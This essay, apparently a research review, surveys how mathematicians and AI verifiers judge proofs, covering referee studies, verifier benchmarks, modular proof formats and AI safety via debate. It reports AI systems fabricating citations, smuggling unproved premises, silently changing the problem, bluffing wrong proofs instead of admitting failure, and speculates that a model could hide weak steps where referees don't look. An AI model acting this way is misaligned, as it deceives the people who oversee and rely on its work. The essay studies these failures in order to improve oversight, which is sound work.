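Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians at an American regional university to think aloud while judging short arguments in number theory, which was nobody's research field. Four arguments supposedly came from students, and four from mathematicians writing for an expository journal. Weber had written one of the second group to be wrong. It claims to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4:

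1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes, and list them.
2. Multiply them together, add 4 and call the result a. Then a also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
3. Any number with remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder.
4. No prime on the list divides a, because each divides the product but not 4.
5. So no prime of this kind divides a, which contradicts step 3.

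The argument introduces a hypothesis, an auxiliary object and a lemma, in that order. The lemma in step 3 is false, because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. The construction can produce this counterexample, since a list containing only the prime 5 gives a = 9. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

The theorem is true, and the plan works with a different auxiliary object. If we double the product, square it and add 1, the result is odd, and every odd prime factor of a square plus one is known to leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

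In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same argument to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. Again every mathematician rejected it, but 8 students accepted it. The test was easy for an expert, though, because the lemma uses only familiar concepts and has a small counterexample, and the readers knew they were looking for mistakes.

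Neither study measured how readers judge the introduction of an object. Weber left variables and explicit assumptions out of the analysis, reasoning that an author may define or assume anything. Inglis and Alcock classified the line that defines *a* as needing no justification. This is right because anyone can calculate *a* from the list, but an object whose existence is in doubt would need justification.

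### When readers rely on examples

Weber counted 225 occasions on which a reader could judge an assertion. The readers accepted 122 of these assertions immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, for these reasons:

| What satisfied the reader | Occasions |
| --- | --- |
| A short proof of the assertion | 15 |
| An informal argument from the properties of the objects | 33 |
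| One example that showed why the assertion holds in general | 7 |
| A failed search for a counterexample | 6 |
| A pattern in several examples | 4 |
| A single example, with no further explanation | 2 |
| Something else | 10 |

One of the assertions the reader accepted from examples was an existence claim, that every positive whole number is an odd number multiplied by a power of 2 (possibly 2⁰, which is 1). The reader tried the numbers 1 to 6 and 8, found no exception and decided that it sounded reasonable. We can prove the claim by halving the number until the result is odd, but the reader didn't give that argument.

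Weber suggests that the readers may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or may have settled for a high degree of confidence. The readers were not asked which. Either way, their knowledge of number theory helped them choose examples likely to expose a false claim. Nobody yet has a stock of such examples for a concept that an AI system has just invented.

Unfamiliarity can make a reader stricter or more trusting. One participant trusted their intuition in analysis, thanks to a "big bag of examples and counterexamples", but felt obliged to check every step in fields like number theory. Another said they were tempted to believe a printed proof in an unfamiliar field, even after getting lost in it.

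### Disagreements about short proofs

Mathematicians also disagree about which lemmas an author may use without stating them. One of the supposed student proofs says that n × n is a multiple of 3 and concludes in the next line that n is too. This follows from the standard lemma that a prime dividing a product divides one of its factors. All eight of Weber's participants noticed the missing lemma. Five judged the proof invalid, two judged it valid, and one would not decide without knowing whether the student's class had already proved the lemma.

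Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians split 5 to 7 on the same proof, 7 to 5 on a proof by contradiction, and 6 to 6 on an argument that the integral of 1/x is the logarithm of x. One mathematician objected to the last argument because the author's definition of the logarithm was unclear. Many textbooks define the logarithm as that integral, which would leave nothing to prove.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger study in which 109 mathematicians judged a single argument from undergraduate calculus and again disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised, which suggests that they had not merely overlooked a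 flaw. Inglis and colleagues conclude that there is no single standard of validity.

Mathematicians seem to disagree mostly about unusual arguments. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one, but over 98% agreed about each of the other three, accepting two typical textbook proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. An AI system that argues in an unusual way may therefore divide its referees even if it makes no mistake.

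### Line by line or by the overall plan?

Seven of Weber's eight participants seemed to look at an argument's structure before its individual lines. They asked, for instance, whether it was a proof by contradiction and whether it made the right assumptions. One participant rejected a proof almost immediately because its second line assumed the conclusion. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine other mathematicians and heard that some readers divide a proof into large blocks and check that the blocks fit together.

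Eye movements, however, suggest that mathematicians don't skim a proof before reading it closely. If the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's 2012 study had skimmed each proof first, they would have looked at its last line early, but on average they first reached it halfway through their reading time. Weber and Mejia-Ramos disputed this analysis, and Inglis and Alcock defended it in *Skimming*. A later eye-tracking study, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence of skimming with research papers either. One mathematician in the 2012 study said she usually scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed otherwise.

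The mathematicians differed from the students in how often they glanced back at the previous line. In the argument with the false lemma, they did this about 15 more times at places where a line needed an unstated reason than elsewhere. For students, the difference was only 5. Experts evidently put much of their effort into the connections between lines. This helps them catch faulty direct steps, but it doesn't tell them whether a new definition is sensible.

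### What journal referees check

A referee for a research journal has a much longer text to check. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, nearly all journal editors, and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. Most papers have only one technical referee, who typically spends eight to ten hours on the paper. Fifty hours is not unusual, and an important proof can take far longer. Conrad had spent months on Masullo's draft before AI models helped other readers find problems in it.

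Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they look for the places in such papers where the main difficulty must lie, rather than reading line by line. They often know where these places are because they have worked on the problem themselves. One said of a well-known question, "Even if the paper is 70 pages, I open to page 37". They also read closely where something looks suspicious, such as a lemma that conflicts with what they know of the field or a technique that seems too weak for the result. The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen, whose work Greiffenhagen summarises, got similar answers from seven mathematicians. They compared a paper's results with what they already knew, checked the surprising ones in detail and skipped much of what seemed plausible.

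Referees accept gaps, because a proof with every detail written out would be unreadable. They are content if they can see how to fill a gap by standard methods, and object if they have tried to fill it and failed. The author can then usually supply the missing detail.

The most famous exception is Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993. Nick Katz, one of the referees, frequently emailed Wiles questions, and one of them exposed a fundamental flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. An auxiliary object called an Euler system did not have all the properties the proof required. In 1994, Wiles and Richard Taylor replaced that part of the argument with another approach.

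Reputation also affects how closely people read. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejía-Ramos and Weber, 2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because an academic journal had published it, and 83% that it was not uncommon for them to be very confident in a published proof because they trusted its author. Among 54 mathematicians with experience as referees, only 39% said they relied on the author while refereeing, and 41% said they did not.

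In an earlier experiment, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed 190 mathematicians an informal argument and told half of them that it came from J. E. Littlewood, a famous mathematician. That half rated it about 17 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than the others did. With simple deductive proofs, the author's name made no difference.

These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they depend on knowing the author or the subject. Greiffenhagen's interviewees trust an author only within the author's own field, and check more carefully when a specialist writes outside it. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for an AI system that writes about everything. A referee facing an entirely new theory also cannot know which page to check first.

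None of the interviewees suggested that authors hide gaps deliberately. They thought mistakes tend to occur in steps the author considers obvious. But an AI system rewarded in training for convincing its readers might learn to put weak steps where referees don't look.

### Four proofs that referees could not settle alone

The same practices have sometimes left doubts about important proofs for years. In the following four cases, the new material lay in different places.

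| Case | What was new | What people doubted | How the doubt ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kepler conjecture | A way to reduce an infinite problem to thousands of cases | The computer calculations | Formal proof, 2014 |
| abc conjecture | An entire theory with its own vocabulary | One corollary | Publication in 2021 did not end it |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | The key theorem of a new theory | The details of its proof | Formal proof, 2022 |
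| Finite simple groups | Methods and results spread over hundreds of papers | Whether the whole was complete and correct | Missing part supplied, 2004; formal proof, 2026 |

**The Kepler conjecture** states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly joint work with Samuel Ferguson. Hales showed that any denser arrangement would produce a network with certain properties. A computer listed all of the several thousand such networks, and further calculations ruled out a denser arrangement in every case. A panel of twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent about four years checking the proof. They reported that they were 99% certain of it but could not certify all the calculations, and the journal published it in 2005.

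Hales had meanwhile begun a project to check the proof formally, which a large team completed in 2014. The formal proof follows a revised version of the argument that divides space differently, so it confirms the theorem and the general strategy but not every line the referees had read.

**The abc conjecture** concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It states, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that few mathematicians could follow. In them, he claimed to prove the conjecture with a new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory.

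Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days discussing the papers with Mochizuki in 2018. They argued in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The corollary is an inequality between quantities that belong to different copies of the real numbers. Scholze and Stix held that if one matches the copies consistently, the inequality no longer gives useful information. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that the theory must keep apart, and so were criticising a simplified theory of their own. A journal based at Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021, but this did not resolve the disagreement.

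Greiffenhagen describes smaller disputes of this kind, in which the referee cannot find a definite error and the author cannot convince the referee. In this case, the two sides disagree about when two of the introduced objects count as the same. A formal proof would have to state every such identification explicitly. A successful one would show that the corollary follows from the definitions. A failed attempt would show much less, because the people making it might have misunderstood the theory.

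**The Liquid Tensor Experiment** began in December 2020, when Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is central to their theory of "liquid vector spaces", part of a new foundation for combining algebra with analysis. Scholze was fairly confident in the proof but had some doubts, and suspected nobody else had examined the details. A group led by Johan Commelin checked the most difficult part in Lean within about six months and the full theorem by July 2022.

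The check revealed one problem that briefly worried Scholze. The written proof had overlooked that a set of numbers can have a greatest lower bound without containing it. For instance, 0 is the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers but is not itself positive. The repair needed only small changes. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace a complicated one that the original proof had taken from the literature, so formalisation improved an introducing step as well as checking it.

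**The classification of finite simple groups** lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries. Each belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. In the early 1980s, mathematicians announced that the classification was complete, but one part relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages.

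According to the historian Alma Steingart, whom Greiffenhagen cites, specialists passed much of the knowledge behind the classification of finite simple groups to one another in person. The community acted as a "sieve" that separated local errors from serious ones. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

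### Does refereeing fail when the whole framework is new?

Three of these cases support the view that referees can miss local errors without much harm, because such errors can be repaired if the idea is sound. Wiles's proof also supports it, although the repair took about a year. The formalised classification is the best evidence, since it covers a huge body of published work by many people rather than a single proof. If refereeing in this field often let fatal errors through, we would expect a complete check to have found many of them, but the errors it found were mostly minor.

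However, these are famous results that specialists cared enough about to repair. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in his own paper while correcting the printer's proofs, after the referee had missed it. He had to withdraw the paper, and someone else proved the result two years later. Mathematicians usually discover such mistakes when they try to use a result, so a paper that nobody uses can stay wrong indefinitely. If AI systems produce papers much faster than people can use them, this check will cover a smaller share of the literature.

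The abc dispute suggests that refereeing fails when a whole framework is new, but it is only one case. Scholze's theory of perfectoid spaces was also new, and other mathematicians accepted it within a few years because they could use it on problems they already cared about. The theory of liquid vector spaces was new too, but its disputed details could be explained well enough for other people to write them in Lean. In the Kepler case, the referees understood the strategy, but there was too much calculation for them to check.

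Novelty therefore seems less of an obstacle than the lack of any independent way to test the new material. A referee who cannot follow a framework can still ask the author to derive a known result from it, work through a small example, or point out the step where older methods failed. An AI system can easily answer such requests. If its answers are clear and correct, people gain some of the familiarity that would otherwise take years of use, though they would still need to check the proof itself.

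## How reliably do AI verifiers catch a false lemma or an invented fact?

A proof can contain one false lemma and be correct everywhere else. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) analyses an example by Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research. The proof concerns whether a certain kind of symmetry group can act on a certain kind of space. It assumes that the group can, then calculates one number in two ways. The first calculation correctly gives 1 or −1. The second gives 0, which would complete a proof by contradiction, but it relies on the false lemma that if one space covers another k times over, its Euler characteristic is k times as large.

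The Euler characteristic of a shape is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, and so on in higher dimensions. If a shape has finitely many of these parts, the lemma is true, because a space that covers it twice has two copies of every part. But the spaces in this proof have infinitely many parts, so mathematicians must define the Euler characteristic differently, and the lemma can fail. Aletheia stated the lemma with several technical conditions that make it look like a textbook theorem but do not make it true. The rest of the proof follows from the lemma.

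A proof checker would have required a proof of the lemma. An AI verifier reads ordinary mathematical prose, in which authors routinely use known results without proving them, so it has to decide whether an unproved lemma is a known result or an invention.

### Invented citations and smuggled premises

Aletheia's question came from a set of ten that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, took from their own research. They knew the answers but had not made them public. The best publicly available AI systems they tried failed on nearly all ten, according to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. Instead of admitting that they were stuck, the systems wrote long, well-formatted proofs that were wrong. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sort the failures into four kinds, using comments by the mathematicians who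 set the questions:

| Failure | Example from First Proof |
| --- | --- |
| Fabricated citation | Lemmas attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist |
| Smuggled premise | A false claim presented as "a fundamental result", with no proof or source |
| Silent change of problem | A solution for the ordinary version of certain polynomials, when the question specified another version |
| Missing global check | A surface smoothed near each corner, with no argument that the smoothed pieces fit together |

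The smuggled premise comes from a question about a probability distribution used in quantum field theory. The question is whether this distribution and a shifted copy of it assign probability zero to the same events, and the correct answer is no. The model began by claiming that the distribution assigns probability zero to the same events as a much simpler one, which is false in three dimensions. Its reasoning from that claim was valid, but the false premise led it to the wrong answer.

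Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and now outdated model, write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong or incomplete. Of their 22 citations, 16 matched a real paper and the search for the other 6 was inconclusive, so no fabrication was confirmed. But every proof relied on at least one important claim it did not justify.

However, the citation search accepted a reference if an author's surname or half the words of the title matched, and it didn't check whether the paper contained the result. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, reports a worse record for stronger models. When no separate program checked their citations, a "high percentage" of those by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 had errors. Some credited a real source with a theorem that it does not contain, a mistake that the citation search would have missed. No exact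 rate of misquotation is available.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee wrote a program to find smuggled premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a model whether the claim needs support. All five claims it flagged did need support, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The problems in the other four were not marked by any such phrase. One of those proofs applied a real theorem about certain integrals to a modified integral that the theorem does not cover. To notice this, a verifier has to check the theorem's conditions against the integral in the proof.

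Eight proofs are too few to estimate how common each failure is, especially since Banerjee and Bhattacharjee deliberately chose three questions that had already produced fabricated citations and smuggled premises. The audit does show that looking up references is not enough to catch false lemmas, because a false lemma may come without a reference.

### A test on 21 research proofs

Sun collected 21 AI-written answers to the First Proof questions. Mathematicians had already judged 11 of the answers valid and 10 invalid. A verifier got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a step that was actually wrong. All the verifiers used GPT-5.4, either directly or through OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The table gives averages over three runs.

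| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex reads the whole proof, with instructions to be strict | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 |

Sun's agent divides a proof into small steps and tries to write out each one in full. For each step, it lists which facts come from earlier in the proof, which come from the mathematical literature and which are routine. Every fact from the literature needs a proof or a precise source, and a reason why it applies. The agent may call a step flawed only if it can state exactly what is false, and it then re-examines that verdict. It accepts a proof once every step has passed, and rejects one if it confirms a flaw or stops making progress.

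The verifiers that read the whole proof at once missed about two invalid proofs each. According to Sun, these proofs made false claims that looked rigorous, about mathematics the model did not know well. Verification one sentence at a time missed only the proof with the false lemma about Euler characteristics. The step-by-step agent rejected even that proof.

Overall, though, the agent and the sentence-by-sentence method each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, because the agent rejected one more valid proof. Its three mistakes all concerned assumptions that specialists make without stating them. Two of the proofs divide by a matrix's diagonal entries. The problem's wording allows those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive. The third proof assumes that a group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. When Sun added this assumption and supplied a sketch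 of the official solution, the agent accepted the proof. A specialist would call these objections pedantic, but an overseer who wants every auxiliary hypothesis stated might welcome them.

A further experiment casts some doubt on the agent's perfect score against invalid proofs. Sun ran the agent ten more times on the part of Aletheia's proof that contains the false lemma, with linearity added as a premise. The agent rejected the proof nine times and accepted it once. When it called the lemma flawed, it did so because the lemma contradicts something established earlier. That is a bad reason, because Aletheia was arguing by contradiction, and a true lemma that led to the same contradiction would have completed the proof.

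Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on oversight has measured whether judges reach the right verdict, with much less attention to whether they find the real flaw. A verifier that rejects one false lemma for a bad reason may accept the next one, and may reject a true lemma for the same reason. To make it possible to test whether judges find the flaw, the paper provides five datasets of long solutions in which experts have marked specific errors. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban.

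A much simpler method judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether a proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from online discussions of the First Proof questions. This is plausible, but similar discussions could also have influenced GPT-5.4, even though Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, so the test can't show which method is best.

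AI systems have also become much better at writing such proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the third batch of First Proof problems, released in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new questions. GPT-6 Astra passed seven and ProofCouncil passed nine. Referees could give an incorrect solution a negative score, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness, which removed the incentive to bluff. These results don't show whether the same systems would recognise a false lemma in someone else's proof.

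### Grading contest solutions

Research proofs with expert verdicts are scarce, so other tests use solutions to mathematics contest problems. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, evaluated 20 models. For the main test, they planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, such as applying a lemma without justification. They designed each error to lower the score by a certain number of points out of 7. Human experts then graded the resulting 48 flawed solutions.

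Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts who graded the same solutions reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, all the models scored below 0.70, which some educational testers treat as the minimum for automated scoring. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53.

The models were often too generous. Ospanov and colleagues compared grading methods on four of them. With a standard prompt and a majority vote over 16 attempts, three of the four awarded between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average. A new method reduced this bias by having a model write a defence of every possible grade, then repeatedly judge how fair the more promising ones are. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from about 0.46 to 0.63. But the method needs a reference solution, which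 an overseer checking a new theorem doesn't have.

Grades are also an indirect measure of whether a verifier can find a false lemma. A model might detect the error but deduct too little, or miss it and deduct points for something else. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests this more directly. It contains 200 AI-written proofs for 80 problems at the level of the olympiads and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, and annotators labelled every step as correct or incorrect.

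Their labelling rule makes it hard to isolate introducing steps, though. A step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier one. If a proof states a false lemma and draws nine valid deductions from it, all ten steps count as incorrect. A verifier that rejects the lemma and correctly calls the other steps valid deductions finds only 10% of the incorrect steps, while one that accepts the lemma but objects to everything after it finds 90%. The rule suits a contest, where the whole solution has to be right, but it is misleading as a test of whether a verifier can spot a false lemma.

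### Stating the premises of every module

Some researchers have tried to make new material easier to see before anyone judges it. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of a formal proof but keep ordinary language. Their method has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a collection of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. It may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the proof never becomes circular.
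2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the premises, the proof and the exact statements of any other modules that the proof uses, which it assumes to be correct.
3. The model collects the objections and decides which are serious enough to report.

One of their examples is an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Lemma 4.2 of the solution states that a certain set S cannot contain both a nonzero number d and its negative, −d. Lemma 5.1 then uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The set {1, −2} satisfies Lemma 4.2 but contains numbers of both signs. Someone reading the whole solution could easily misremember the earlier lemma. The model that checked Lemma 5.1 was given the exact wording of Lemma 4.2, and it rejected the module.

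On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the incorrect steps both with pseudo-formalisation and by reading the proofs directly, given eight attempts with each method. With pseudo-formalisation, it wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Barkallah and colleagues also tried simpler variants, including judging each original step in isolation without rewriting the proof. This gave worse results, so the benefit does not come only from looking at smaller pieces.

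Errors were much harder to find in research papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed an error in a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. Even with eight attempts, both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors, although pseudo-formalisation found more than the other method. Both also reported several other errors per paper. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or mentioned, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

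Their third test used answers to the second batch of First Proof problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes this batch as a more formal benchmark than the first, with graded solutions. Four AI systems submitted 39 solutions, and at least two specialists refereed each solution. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs contained many errors, then kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones containing 24 errors. To get credit, a verifier had to locate an error and explain what was wrong. Both methods used GPT-5.5.

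| | Direct reading | Pseudo-formalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referees' errors that the verifier found | 54% | 66% |
| Verifier's objections that matched a referee's error | 76% | 77% |

With more attempts, pseudo-formalisation found 71% of the errors, while direct reading hardly improved. The calculation treats the referees' lists as complete, but referees overlook things, so some of the unmatched objections may be right. The test included only three correct proofs, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would reject a sound argument.

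One of the 24 errors is a faulty definition. The proof introduces a technical object called a boundary piece but defines it differently from the theory the proof relies on. A verifier can't find such an error by checking whether the later steps follow. For this test, Barkallah and colleagues therefore told both verifiers to look up cited definitions, confirm that every cited result applies and search for counterexamples.

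A model rewriting a proof might silently repair a false step, as ChatGPT did when Bastounis and colleagues had it translate a faulty proof into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues guard against this with an extra pass that compares the two versions and corrects differences, but this check also relies on a model. They suggest training AI systems to write proofs as modules from the start.

### A justification for every change

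Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) propose a stricter format in *Theoria*. Their system, of the same name, turns an argument into a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far and what it still has to find. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by the problem statement, a calculation, or a citation. A separate judge checks whether each justification covers the whole change.

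For example, a calculation can change 2x + 3 = 7 into x = 2, but it cannot divide both sides of an equation by y unless an earlier state establishes that y is not 0.

Now suppose that a problem mentions a prime p and a whole number a, and the solution claims that aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. This is Fermat's little theorem, but the theorem holds only if p does not divide a. With p = 5 and a = 2, we get 2⁴ = 16, which leaves remainder 1. With a = 10, we get 10,000, which leaves remainder 0. In ordinary prose, the solution could cite the theorem and move on. In Theoria, it would have to look like this:

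| New line in the state | Justification |
| --- | --- |
| p is prime and a is a whole number | Stated in the problem |
| p does not divide a | None |
| aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p | Citation of Fermat's little theorem |

The hidden premise is now a line of its own, so a judge can see that nothing supports it. If the solution leaves that line out, the judge should reject the last step, because the earlier state doesn't include the theorem's condition. The format makes a hidden premise easier to notice, but the judge must already know the condition to see that it's missing.

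Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that Theoria's format would help catch hidden premises and fabricated citations but not other errors. They tested this on 95 machine-generated arguments from 15 fields, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 with web search judged the arguments twice, once using Theoria's format and once assessing each argument as a whole.

| Planted error | Arguments | Caught with Theoria's format | Caught by a single overall judgement |
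| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

The results fit the prediction well. Nearly all the advantage comes from catching hidden premises, since the overall judgement missed more than a third of them. However, nobody had optimised these errors to deceive Theoria's judges, and a planted error may be easier to find than one that a capable system makes while working on a hard problem.

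There is less evidence on false alarms. In a smaller test, neither method wrongly rejected any of the six correct arguments. The larger test included 15 correct arguments, but Saldivar and Slivinski give no results for them.

In a trial on 185 expert-level questions, Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. It declined to certify the other 80, including 58 that were correct. Those 58 made up 37% of all the correct answers, and Theoria often declined them because it could not put the reasoning into the required form. Simply asking a model to rate its confidence in each answer worked just as well. Of the 105 answers it rated highest, 97 or 98 were correct, depending on the model.

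The methods tended to fail on different questions. At least one of Theoria and the two confidence-rating models wrongly approved an answer on 15 questions, but all three did so on only 2. A majority vote among them approved 109 answers, of which 102 were correct. An overseer could therefore gain more by combining different kinds of verifier than by looking for the best one.

Saldivar and Slivinski also identify errors that their format cannot expose. If a word gradually changes its meaning during an argument, each change may have a valid justification. The danger is greater with new concepts, because a judge has no settled usage to compare them with. Theoria can also misread the problem at the start, for example by taking "at most" to mean "at least", and then reason correctly about the wrong question.

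### The Masullo draft

AI models helped readers find problems within hours in Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is far longer than any proof in these tests. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text before releasing it. He wrote that the proof was looking good so far, and asked readers to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps. Five days later, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Masullo considered the manuscript far from ready.

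The speed is impressive, because Conrad had already spent months on the text, but the case doesn't give us a detection rate. In the later note that Torres quotes, Vakil doesn't explain whether a lemma was false or an argument was merely incomplete. We also don't know how many mistaken objections the models produced, because the readers may have discarded those before they wrote to Vakil. Rejecting a long proof is easier than approving one, since a single real error is enough to reject it. Finding no errors would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct.

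### Are verifiers worse at introducing steps?

None of these datasets has separate scores for introducing steps and direct steps. Theoria's test comes closest, because a hidden premise and a fabricated citation both bring something new into an argument. But it has no separate categories for unsuitable definitions, nonexistent objects, or false lemmas with faulty proofs.

A label such as "Lemma 4.1" shows where a research paper has an error, but not how the error affects the main result. In one of the papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, Lemma 4.1 had a calculation error, and the main results still held after it was corrected. In another, the proof of Lemma 5 was wrong, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. The benchmark counts each as one error in a lemma.

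A verifier with a good overall score could still miss many errors in introducing steps. For example, if nine errors in ten occur in direct steps, a verifier that catches 95% of those but only half of the errors in introducing steps would catch about 90% overall. If an AI system rarely makes mistakes in direct steps but sometimes invents a lemma, many more of its errors would get past this verifier than the overall score suggests.

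To measure the difference, researchers would have to label what each step introduces and give the verifier credit for flagging the first false step, not the valid deductions that follow from it. They would also need many correct lemmas and definitions the verifier has never seen, since it could otherwise score well by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Without such a test, an overseer has good reason to ask for a proof or an exact source for every lemma, even when the verifier has a high overall score.

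## Can a debate expose a false claim that one side has introduced?

An AI verifier has to judge an unfamiliar lemma by itself. In a debate, a second AI system, as capable as the one that introduced the lemma, can win by showing that it is false. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this method at OpenAI. In its simplest form, a debate goes as follows:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each gives an answer.
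2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, because one successful objection is enough to win. The debate therefore follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments.

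Researchers hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, two copies of a model that train against each other should learn to answer honestly, because false answers would lose. After training, the model can answer without a debate. Elizabeth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who tested the method with human debaters, pointed out in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript supports the winning answer only if the opponent would have attacked any false claim.

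### A game of "there is" and "for every"

Irving and colleagues support this hope with a theorem in which a simple program takes the judge's place. The theorem treats a statement as a game. Alice tries to show that the statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Alice chooses a value for every variable that follows "there is", and Bob chooses one for every variable that follows "for every". The judge then checks whether the rest of the statement is true for those values. Take this example:

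There is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y).

Both variables can be true or false. If Alice makes x true, both brackets are true whatever Bob chooses, and she wins. If she makes x false, Bob can win by making y true, which makes "x or not y" false. The statement is true because Alice can always win by making x true, yet the judge has to check only one pair of values.

Alice chooses x as a witness, and Bob chooses y to try to refute it. The order in which they choose can decide who wins. Alice can win with "for every y, there is an x such that exactly one of them is true", because she sees Bob's choice first and can pick the opposite. If she has to choose x first, Bob can win by copying her choice.

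Lemmas fit this pattern too. Suppose Alice supports a conclusion C with a lemma L. She has to defend both L and L → C, and Bob chooses which to attack. If C is false, at least one of the two must be false, so Bob always has a false claim to attack.

In longer games, the same kind of judge can decide harder questions. In the table below, q is the question, H is the judge's test, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

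| Who speaks | What the debate decides | Complexity class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob in turn, for polynomially many rounds | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

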